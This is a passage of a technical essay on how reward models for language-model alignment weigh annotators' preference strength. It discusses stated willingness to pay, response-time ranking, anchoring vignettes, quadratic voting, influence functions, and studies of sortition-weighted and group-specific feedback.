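In a better test, labelers compared pairs of whole models that differed on just three prompts, so they could judge the models directly. Across 401 cases, training on the stated amounts put more weight on the labeler's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. This is good evidence that stated amounts capture the relative importance of improvements to one person, although the researchers chose this version of the test after it gave promising results in a pilot.

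The results for a full language model are more modest.

| Test | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the improvement is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the improvement is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

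Training on amounts shifts effort from style to substance, as intended, without getting many more choices right.

### Why dollars do not compare people

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, on the grounds that multiplying a reward function by a constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. That is true of one person's rewards, but dividing several people's amounts by different numbers before pooling them is variance normalization, which discards any evidence that one person has more at stake than another. This suits their purpose because they want to learn one developer's preference and use the labelers to measure it.

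Keeping the original dollars would not solve the problem either. Suppose a person with income Y gets utility log Y from money. For an improvement with utility gain g, they would pay the amount w that satisfies

log Y − log(Y − w) = g, so w = Y (1 − e^(−g)).

The amount someone would pay is proportional to their income. With g = 0.001, someone with $15,000 a year would pay $15 and someone with $150,000 would pay $150, although both gain the same amount of utility. Adding up dollars would give the richer person ten times the weight. Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation removes this bias but also removes real differences in need. If the developer knew everyone's income and trusted the logarithmic utility function, dividing by income would be better, but using that function means assuming that a 1% change in income matters equally to everyone.

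The amounts in the study were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 review by James Murphy and colleagues for the claim that stated and paid amounts are not very different. In that review's median study, stated values were about a third higher than paid ones, and some studies had much larger gaps. If a person overstates every amount by a third, the relative sizes of that person's preferences stay the same. But if people overstate by different factors, those who overstate more gain more influence.

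Real payments can give annotators a reason to state their true willingness to pay. The researcher draws a price at random and sells the annotator the better response at that price only if the annotator's stated amount is at least as high. An annotator who overstates may pay more than the response is worth to them, and one who understates may miss a chance to buy it for less than it is worth. This is awkward to arrange for training data because the annotator usually has no use for the response. Labelers in the study earned about $15 an hour plus bonuses for agreeing with one another, and those bonuses reward guessing other people's valuations as well as reporting one's own.

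### What response times can separate

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions, evidence accumulates noisily at an average speed v until it reaches a level a in favour of one option. A more cautious person has a higher a. With the noise set to a standard size, the log-odds of picking the better option are 2av, and the average decision time is (a/v) tanh(av).

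Log-odds of 3, like Ana's, could come from a = 1.5 and v = 1, or from a = 0.5 and v = 3. Both give the same choice rate, but decisions take nine times as long in the first, more cautious case. Response times therefore show whether Ana is consistent because she takes her time or because the evidence reaches her quickly, which choices alone cannot show. But v is itself a product of how much she cares and how fast she reads and judges. An expert who cares little can have the same v as a novice who cares a lot, so comparing v across people does not show who cares more.

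*ResponseRank* avoids modelling the timing in this detail. The method sorts one annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce the order:

1. Group the comparisons by annotator, and if necessary into smaller sets of similar tasks.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons by response time, treating faster choices as stronger preferences.
3. Add an artificial item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom of each ranking.
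4. Fit the rewards so that the gaps between chosen and rejected responses follow the ranking, using the Plackett–Luce model.

The artificial item teaches the model which response the annotator chose, since every gap has to beat 0. If two comparisons have gaps of 2 and 1, the model gives the correct ranking a probability of

e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.49,

compared with 0.22 for the ranking that swaps the two comparisons. With one comparison per group, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

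In tests on simulated choices where some annotators were generally faster than others, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary training on the full dataset while using 61–83% of the data. A method that converted response times directly into reward gaps did worse than ignoring the times, because it assigned strong preferences to annotators who were merely fast.

Ranking response times within each person prevents this mistake. Ben's ranking stays the same if he takes twice as long as Ana over everything, or if he pauses for ten minutes on a comparison that was already his slowest. But the ranking can't show how strong his preferences are compared with hers, because multiplying all of his utility gaps by ten leaves their order unchanged. With enough varied comparisons, the order of one person's gaps can determine their relative sizes, but not a common unit for comparing them with other people's.

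Response times were much less useful on real data. In MultiPref, ranking by time did poorly, perhaps because the recorded times include the work of filling in labels and justifications. Ranking each annotator's comparisons by whether they had called the preference slight or clear improved the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The best signal was how many of the four annotators agreed on each pair, which raised the score by 3.0 points.

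This version compares pairs across annotators rather than grouping them by person. Agreement can improve a reward model, but it is a poor measure of how strongly anyone feels. If all four annotators slightly prefer the same response, that pair ranks above one where three slightly prefer one response and the fourth strongly prefers the other. Using agreement as a measure of strength therefore gives even less weight to questions on which a minority disagrees.

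### Giving everyone the same reference point

If people use a scale differently, the simplest adjustment is to have everyone rate the same pair of responses as an anchor. The developer then rescales each person's ratings so that the gap between the two anchor responses is the same for everyone. Whitfill and Slocum collected some of their data similarly, by setting a reference improvement to 1 and asking for other values relative to it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends repeated ratings of "clear case" items, on which any attentive annotator should agree, but uses them to measure consistency rather than preference strength.

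Anchor items work only if they are worth the same to everyone. If the anchor is a fix to a badly formatted table, a blind user may gain ten times as much from it as a sighted user. Rescaling their rewards so that the fix is worth the same to both would then shrink the blind user's other preferences by a factor of ten relative to the sighted user's.

Anchoring vignettes avoid this by also asking respondents to rate short descriptions of other people. Gary King and three colleagues introduced them for international surveys in 2004. When asked directly, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. But one vignette described a man who can't vote and suffers in silence, and more than 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below his. Adjusting for the vignette ratings reversed the countries' order.

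Suppose an annotation form describes one user who has to scroll a little further and another whose screen reader can't read the answer at all. Ana and Ben rate how much each problem matters, and then how much they each care about the length of replies.

| | Extra scrolling | Unreadable answer | Own concern about length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Ben | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Ben rates his own concern higher than Ana rates hers, but his rating only equals the one he gives to a little scrolling. Ana's rating is halfway between her ratings of the two vignettes. Using two vignettes lets us correct for people who give high numbers in general and for people who spread their numbers widely.

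The method works only if all annotators see each described user's problem as equally serious, and each annotator applies the same standard to the vignettes as to themselves. The first assumption is an interpersonal comparison, though people may agree on it more easily than on the value of a short reply. The second fails if annotators want to influence the model. Ben could give his preferences more weight by rating his own concern as 10 or by giving the vignettes low ratings.

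### Fixed budgets and exaggeration

People are tempted to exaggerate when there is no penalty for reporting strong feelings. If everyone writes "much better" every time, the labels add nothing to ordinary comparisons. Paid annotators may have little reason to exaggerate, but users who give feedback on a model they rely on often have a reason to.

If each annotator gets a fixed budget of, say, 100 points to spread over all comparisons, stressing one preference means giving up influence on another. This doesn't guarantee honest answers. When every point has the same effect on the outcome, someone who wants to maximize their own gain should put all 100 points on the comparison they care about most, which hides how much the others matter to them.

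Quadratic voting corrects this by charging v² points for v votes. Suppose each vote on comparison k brings an expected gain proportional to the person's utility gap g_k, and a point is worth λ to them because they could spend it elsewhere. They choose v_k to maximize

g_k v_k − λ v_k²,

which gives v_k = g_k / (2λ). Votes are now proportional to gaps, so they reveal relative sizes. This assumes that people believe a vote is equally likely to matter on every comparison. If Ana expects short replies to win anyway, she should save her points for something closer.

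Even with a budget, votes don't show whether one person's preferences are stronger than another's. With 25 points, someone with gaps of 3 and 4 casts 3 and 4 votes, and so does someone with gaps of 0.3 and 0.4, because unspent points are worthless. The budget in effect divides each person's gaps by the square root of the sum of their squares, much like variance normalization. The votes reflect welfare correctly only if that square root, which measures how much a person has at stake, is the same for everyone.

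A developer could combine the two remedies by using quadratic voting to measure the relative sizes of each annotator's gaps and a single vignette question about one of those gaps to set the annotator's scale. Annotators could still exaggerate on the vignette question, but they would have only one answer to distort, and the developer could check it against known facts about their circumstances, such as whether they use a screen reader.

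## Measured effects of annotator weighting on model behaviour

Better measures of preference strength are worth collecting only if giving people different weights changes what a model does. For small changes in pooled training, there is a formula. Let L_i(θ) be annotator i's average loss when the reward model has parameters θ, and let w_i be the weight the developer puts on that loss. The fitted parameters θ̂ minimize Σ_i w_i L_i(θ), so the weighted gradients Σ_i w_i ∇L_i(θ̂) add up to zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to w_i gives

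∂θ̂/∂w_i = −H⁻¹ ∇L_i(θ̂), with H = Σ_j w_j ∇²L_j(θ̂).

The vector −∇L_i is the direction in which changing the parameters most quickly reduces the loss on annotator i's labels. The Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply the loss on the full dataset rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. Multiplying the vector by the inverse of H gives what statisticians call an influence function.

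With equal numbers of comparisons from Ana and Ben, the short reply wins 61% of them and has a pooled reward gap of 0.45. Ana's pull is her choice rate minus the model's prediction, 0.95 − 0.61 = 0.34, and H is 2 × 0.61 × 0.39 ≈ 0.48. Raising her weight by 10% should therefore widen the gap by 0.1 × 0.34 / 0.48, or about 0.07, and refitting the model gives the same result. With τ = 1, the tuned model then writes short replies 63% of the time instead of 61%.

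If Ben had made the same choices as Ana, the model would already predict both their choices, both gradients would be zero, and changing their weights would have no effect. So reweighting can't remove a bias that all annotators share. Ferrara and colleagues had to model such a bias explicitly, which removed about half of the extra length that DPO added to answers on MultiPref.

When annotators disagree, the effect depends on how close the pooled rewards are. A shift of 0.07 changes which of two replies scores higher only if their rewards were less than 0.07 apart. A tuned policy responds more gradually, but a weak KL penalty magnifies the shift's effect. At τ = 0.1, a shift of 0.07 doubles the odds of a short reply.

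Researchers can also use influence functions to examine individual labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that they can detect labeler biases in preference data and help non-experts label more like experts. This requires a standard for good labels, which doesn't exist when people want different things.

### A quota panel and reweighted raters

Larger changes in weight require training new models. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used sortition, the selection of people by lottery, as in citizens' assemblies. They drew a panel of 145 people from the PRISM raters that roughly matched US adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. A second method kept every rater's data and weighted it by that rater's probability of being selected in the lottery.

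They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters using DPO and evaluated them on 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped write for an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table shows how many of the four models it was compared with each 8-billion-parameter model outranked on average.

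| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| All raters, reweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the quota-panel model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time (95% interval 60.2% to 63.4%), and the reweighted model did so 52.0% of the time (50.6% to 53.4%). Reweighting's advantage over unweighted training grew from 0.04 rivals in the smallest model to 0.08 in the largest, while the quota panel's advantage was about half a rival at every size.

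It is doubtful that better representation explains most of the quota panel's lead. Sana and colleagues prove that the reweighted loss equals the panel's loss averaged over all the panels that the lottery could have drawn. If representation explained most of the gain, reweighting should have captured most of it too, but it did not.

Either this panel was unusual or the smaller dataset helped. Every model received the same number of updates, equivalent to two passes through the full data or about twenty through the panel's. The two models with the least data ranked first and second. When Sana and colleagues cut the panel's training to about twelve passes, to match the size of the other models' parameter changes, the panel's model still came first. Training on a panel of 145 raters drawn without quotas would help to separate the two explanations, but they did not do this. The confidence intervals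 can't separate them either, because they are computed by resampling the judge's rankings, with the panel and training run held fixed.

Besides using selection probabilities, the reweighting method divides each rater's loss by the number of pairs that rater supplied. Some of its small gain may come from this equalization and have nothing to do with demographics.

All of these methods turn any difference between a rater's slider scores into an ordinary preference, so a rater who gives 51 and 50 produces the same label as one who gives 100 and 1.

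### Feedback from different social groups

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, on five-point scales. The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on feedback from one social group at a time. Whenever they compared two groups, they used the same number of ratings from each. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time.

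| Feedback compared | Quality | Difference, pooled over seven models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

These p-values correspond to 95% intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.09 for the political contrast, 0.02 to 0.07 for the ethnic contrast and −0.06 to −0.01 for the gender contrast. The effects are real but modest, and training on one quality did not significantly change the other.

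These effects are harder to interpret. Conservative and Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, yet models trained on their feedback scored lower on emotional awareness. These participants may define emotional awareness differently or just use the scale more generously. Members of the same group also disagreed considerably. For toxicity ratings, a standard measure of agreement that equals 1 when agreement is perfect was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group.

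The treatment of disagreement had larger effects than the choice of group. The next table shows the change in toxicity compared with an untrained model.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

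The amount of data probably explains part of this pattern. Raters disagreed about 85% of the responses, so requiring full agreement discards most of them. But averaging reduced toxicity by over 50% more than using one rater did, even though both methods leave a single rating for each response. Averaging may have worked better because it keeps some information about dissenting raters and the strength of their ratings. Converting the five-point ratings to a yes-or-no judgement also weakened the effect, from −0.242 to −0.198.

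Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods improve safety. Their results support this if safety means lower toxicity as GPT-4o-mini scores it. The results don't show that the models came closer to what the dissenting raters wanted, since some of those raters may have dissented because they found the responses harmless.

### How much disagreement a reward model can learn

Reweighting can matter only where annotators disagree, and they often do. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including pairs omitted from the published HelpSteer2. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed, meaning that annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Most disputes involved things such as length, format or an ambiguous request.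 Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disputes they classified in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

A reward model trained on MultiPref separated the two responses about as widely on disputed pairs as on pairs with high agreement. After training on majority labels, it gave the higher-scoring response an average win probability of 79% on high-agreement pairs and 80% on disputed pairs. Training on every annotator's label lowered these figures to about 67% and 66%. With only four judgements per pair, the model relies on patterns across pairs, such as a general preference for detailed answers, and applies them even where people are divided. A win probability of 66% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.7, which is much too large for a 10% change in one annotator's weight to reverse.

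A developer could fit individual rewards instead, but it is unclear how much they would add. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give user i the reward

r_i(x, y) = e(x, y) · V( m + δ_i ),

where e(x, y) is a language model's internal representation of the response, V is a small set of reward directions that everyone shares, m holds the population's weights on those directions, and δ_i is the user's deviation. They fitted this model to 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 pairs each. It predicted 67% of new choices correctly, compared with 64% for an existing reward model. Setting every δ_i to zero changed the accuracy by only −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The whole improvement therefore came from the shared part. Individual deviations gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either,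 where each person supplies far less data.

The method can find individual preferences when they are strong enough. On simulated users with conflicting tastes, the reward fitted to a user predicted that user's choices about 40 points better than a reward fitted to another user did. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposing preferences in PRISM's real responses, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that they could still have missed weaker preferences, or preferences that the representation encodes differently.

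Their accuracy measure cannot detect differences in scale, because multiplying a user's reward by any positive number doesn't change the predicted choices. If everyone's reward were a positive multiple of one shared reward, any positively weighted sum would rank the responses in the same order, so scale wouldn't matter. The disputed pairs in MultiPref suggest that people differ in more than scale. But a developer who can't predict which annotators will prefer which response will mostly be weighting errors in the individual reward models.

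### What reweighting does to welfare

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use the influence formula to calculate how total welfare changes when one annotator's answer to one question gets slightly more weight. They measure each person's welfare as the gain from using the model compared with picking responses at random. In pooled training, the effects of these weight changes average to zero across the data. Every effect would be zero if the weights were the best possible, but pooled training doesn't ensure this, so a developer could often raise total welfare by shifting weight from labels with negative effects to labels with positive ones.

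The developer can't tell which labels those are without already knowing how people's utilities compare. Ana's labels favour the short reply, so giving them more weight raises total welfare only if she gains more from short replies than Ben loses. The table uses the three explanations of their choices that were possible at the outset.

| What might be true | Effect of giving Ana slightly more weight | Share of label weight Ana needs |
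|---|---|---|
| Ana cares three times as much | Welfare rises | 68% |
| Both care equally | No effect | 34% |
| Ben cares twice as much | Welfare falls | 16% |

The last column shows the share of the weight on this pair that Ana's labels would need for the pooled reward gap to match the average utility gap. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such weights always exist if the developer can set them separately for each person and question. Label weights can therefore substitute for reward scales, but choosing them requires the same information that comparisons don't reveal.

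They also fitted a reward to each of 2,387 Community Alignment annotators, using 15 interpretable features, and treated these rewards as utilities. Some annotators were worse off than under random choice whether the developer maximized total welfare, pooled the comparisons, or let a randomly chosen annotator decide each question. Guaranteeing every annotator a minimum level of welfare prevented this but lowered the average. A few people whose preferences were hard to accommodate accounted for most of the reduction.

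Letting a random annotator decide, which ignores how strongly people feel, achieved 26% less total welfare than the best policy. Pooled training approaches the same rule when annotators choose without noise and contribute equally to every question. The 26% doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring scale, because letting a random annotator decide loses welfare even when everyone feels equally strongly. If every question splits such a group 80 to 20, the random annotator picks the minority's option a fifth of the time, which loses 40% of the possible welfare.

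Estimates for individuals are also uncertain. The researchers estimated each person's effect on every other person's welfare separately for two random halves of the data, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. In a kidney-allocation dataset with around 480 comparisons per person, the correlation was 0.90.

### Separating scale from inclusion and label counts

A weighting experiment can change which annotators are included, how much each annotator's labels count, or how large each annotator's rewards are relative to the others'. Most experiments change one or both of the first two.

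| Comparison | People included | Weight of each person's labels | Relative reward scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota panel and all raters | Changes | Changes | Not controlled |
| Reweighted and unweighted raters | Same | Changes | Not controlled |
| One social group and another | Changes | Equal totals for the two groups | Not controlled |
| More decisive choices by everyone, in Wojtowicz and colleagues | Same | Same | Everyone's rewards grow by the same factor |

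In pooled training, a decisive annotator can have nearly twice the influence of a hesitant one who supplies as many labels, so equalizing label weights doesn't equalize scale. A quota panel could therefore change a model partly because its members happen to choose more consistently. RE-PO's gains on MultiPref came from reweighting labels. P-GRPO does rescale rewards, but it was tested on recommendations that each user receives separately.

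A direct test of scale would fit each annotator's reward model once and then leave it alone:

1. Choose a set of prompts with several candidate responses each, and score every response with every annotator's reward model.
2. For each prompt, find the response with the highest sum of fitted rewards.
3. Multiply each annotator's rewards by a positive factor, add them up again, and count the prompts on which a different response wins.
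4. Repeat this with many sets of factors, from mild to extreme.

If a test keeps the people, their labels and their individual rankings the same, only relative scale can change which response has the highest sum. None of the experiments above does this. Wojtowicz and colleagues come closest, but their factor is the same for everyone, so it can't change the winner. Such a test takes little compute because it needs no further training. Developers could then tune two language models on the sums that differ most, to see how much the difference affects the responses users get.

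The choice of scale factors can change which response wins. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer one response by 1 unit and the other 45 prefer its rival by 1 unit. If each annotator's factor varies independently, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the total gap has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, so the winner changes about 16% of the time. With 1,000 annotators split the same way, the winner changes less than 0.1% of the time, because independent errors in scale largely cancel out in a large pool.

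Errors that a whole group shares don't cancel. If everyone in the 45% has the same scale factor, any factor above 55/45, or about 1.22, changes the winner however many annotators there are. The test should therefore also apply one factor to a whole group, such as speakers of one language, subject experts, or the staff of one annotation company.

The test also needs a baseline for estimation error. The developer could fit each annotator's reward model twice, on separate halves of that person's labels, and count how often the two sets of models give different winners with all the scale factors left at 1. With as little data per person as PRISM provides, the winners could differ often, and a change of scale would matter only if it altered more winners than this baseline.

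The range of factors should come from outside evidence, such as annotators' ratings of the same vignettes. Without that limit, a large enough factor makes almost any annotator's favourite win, as in the three-annotator example.
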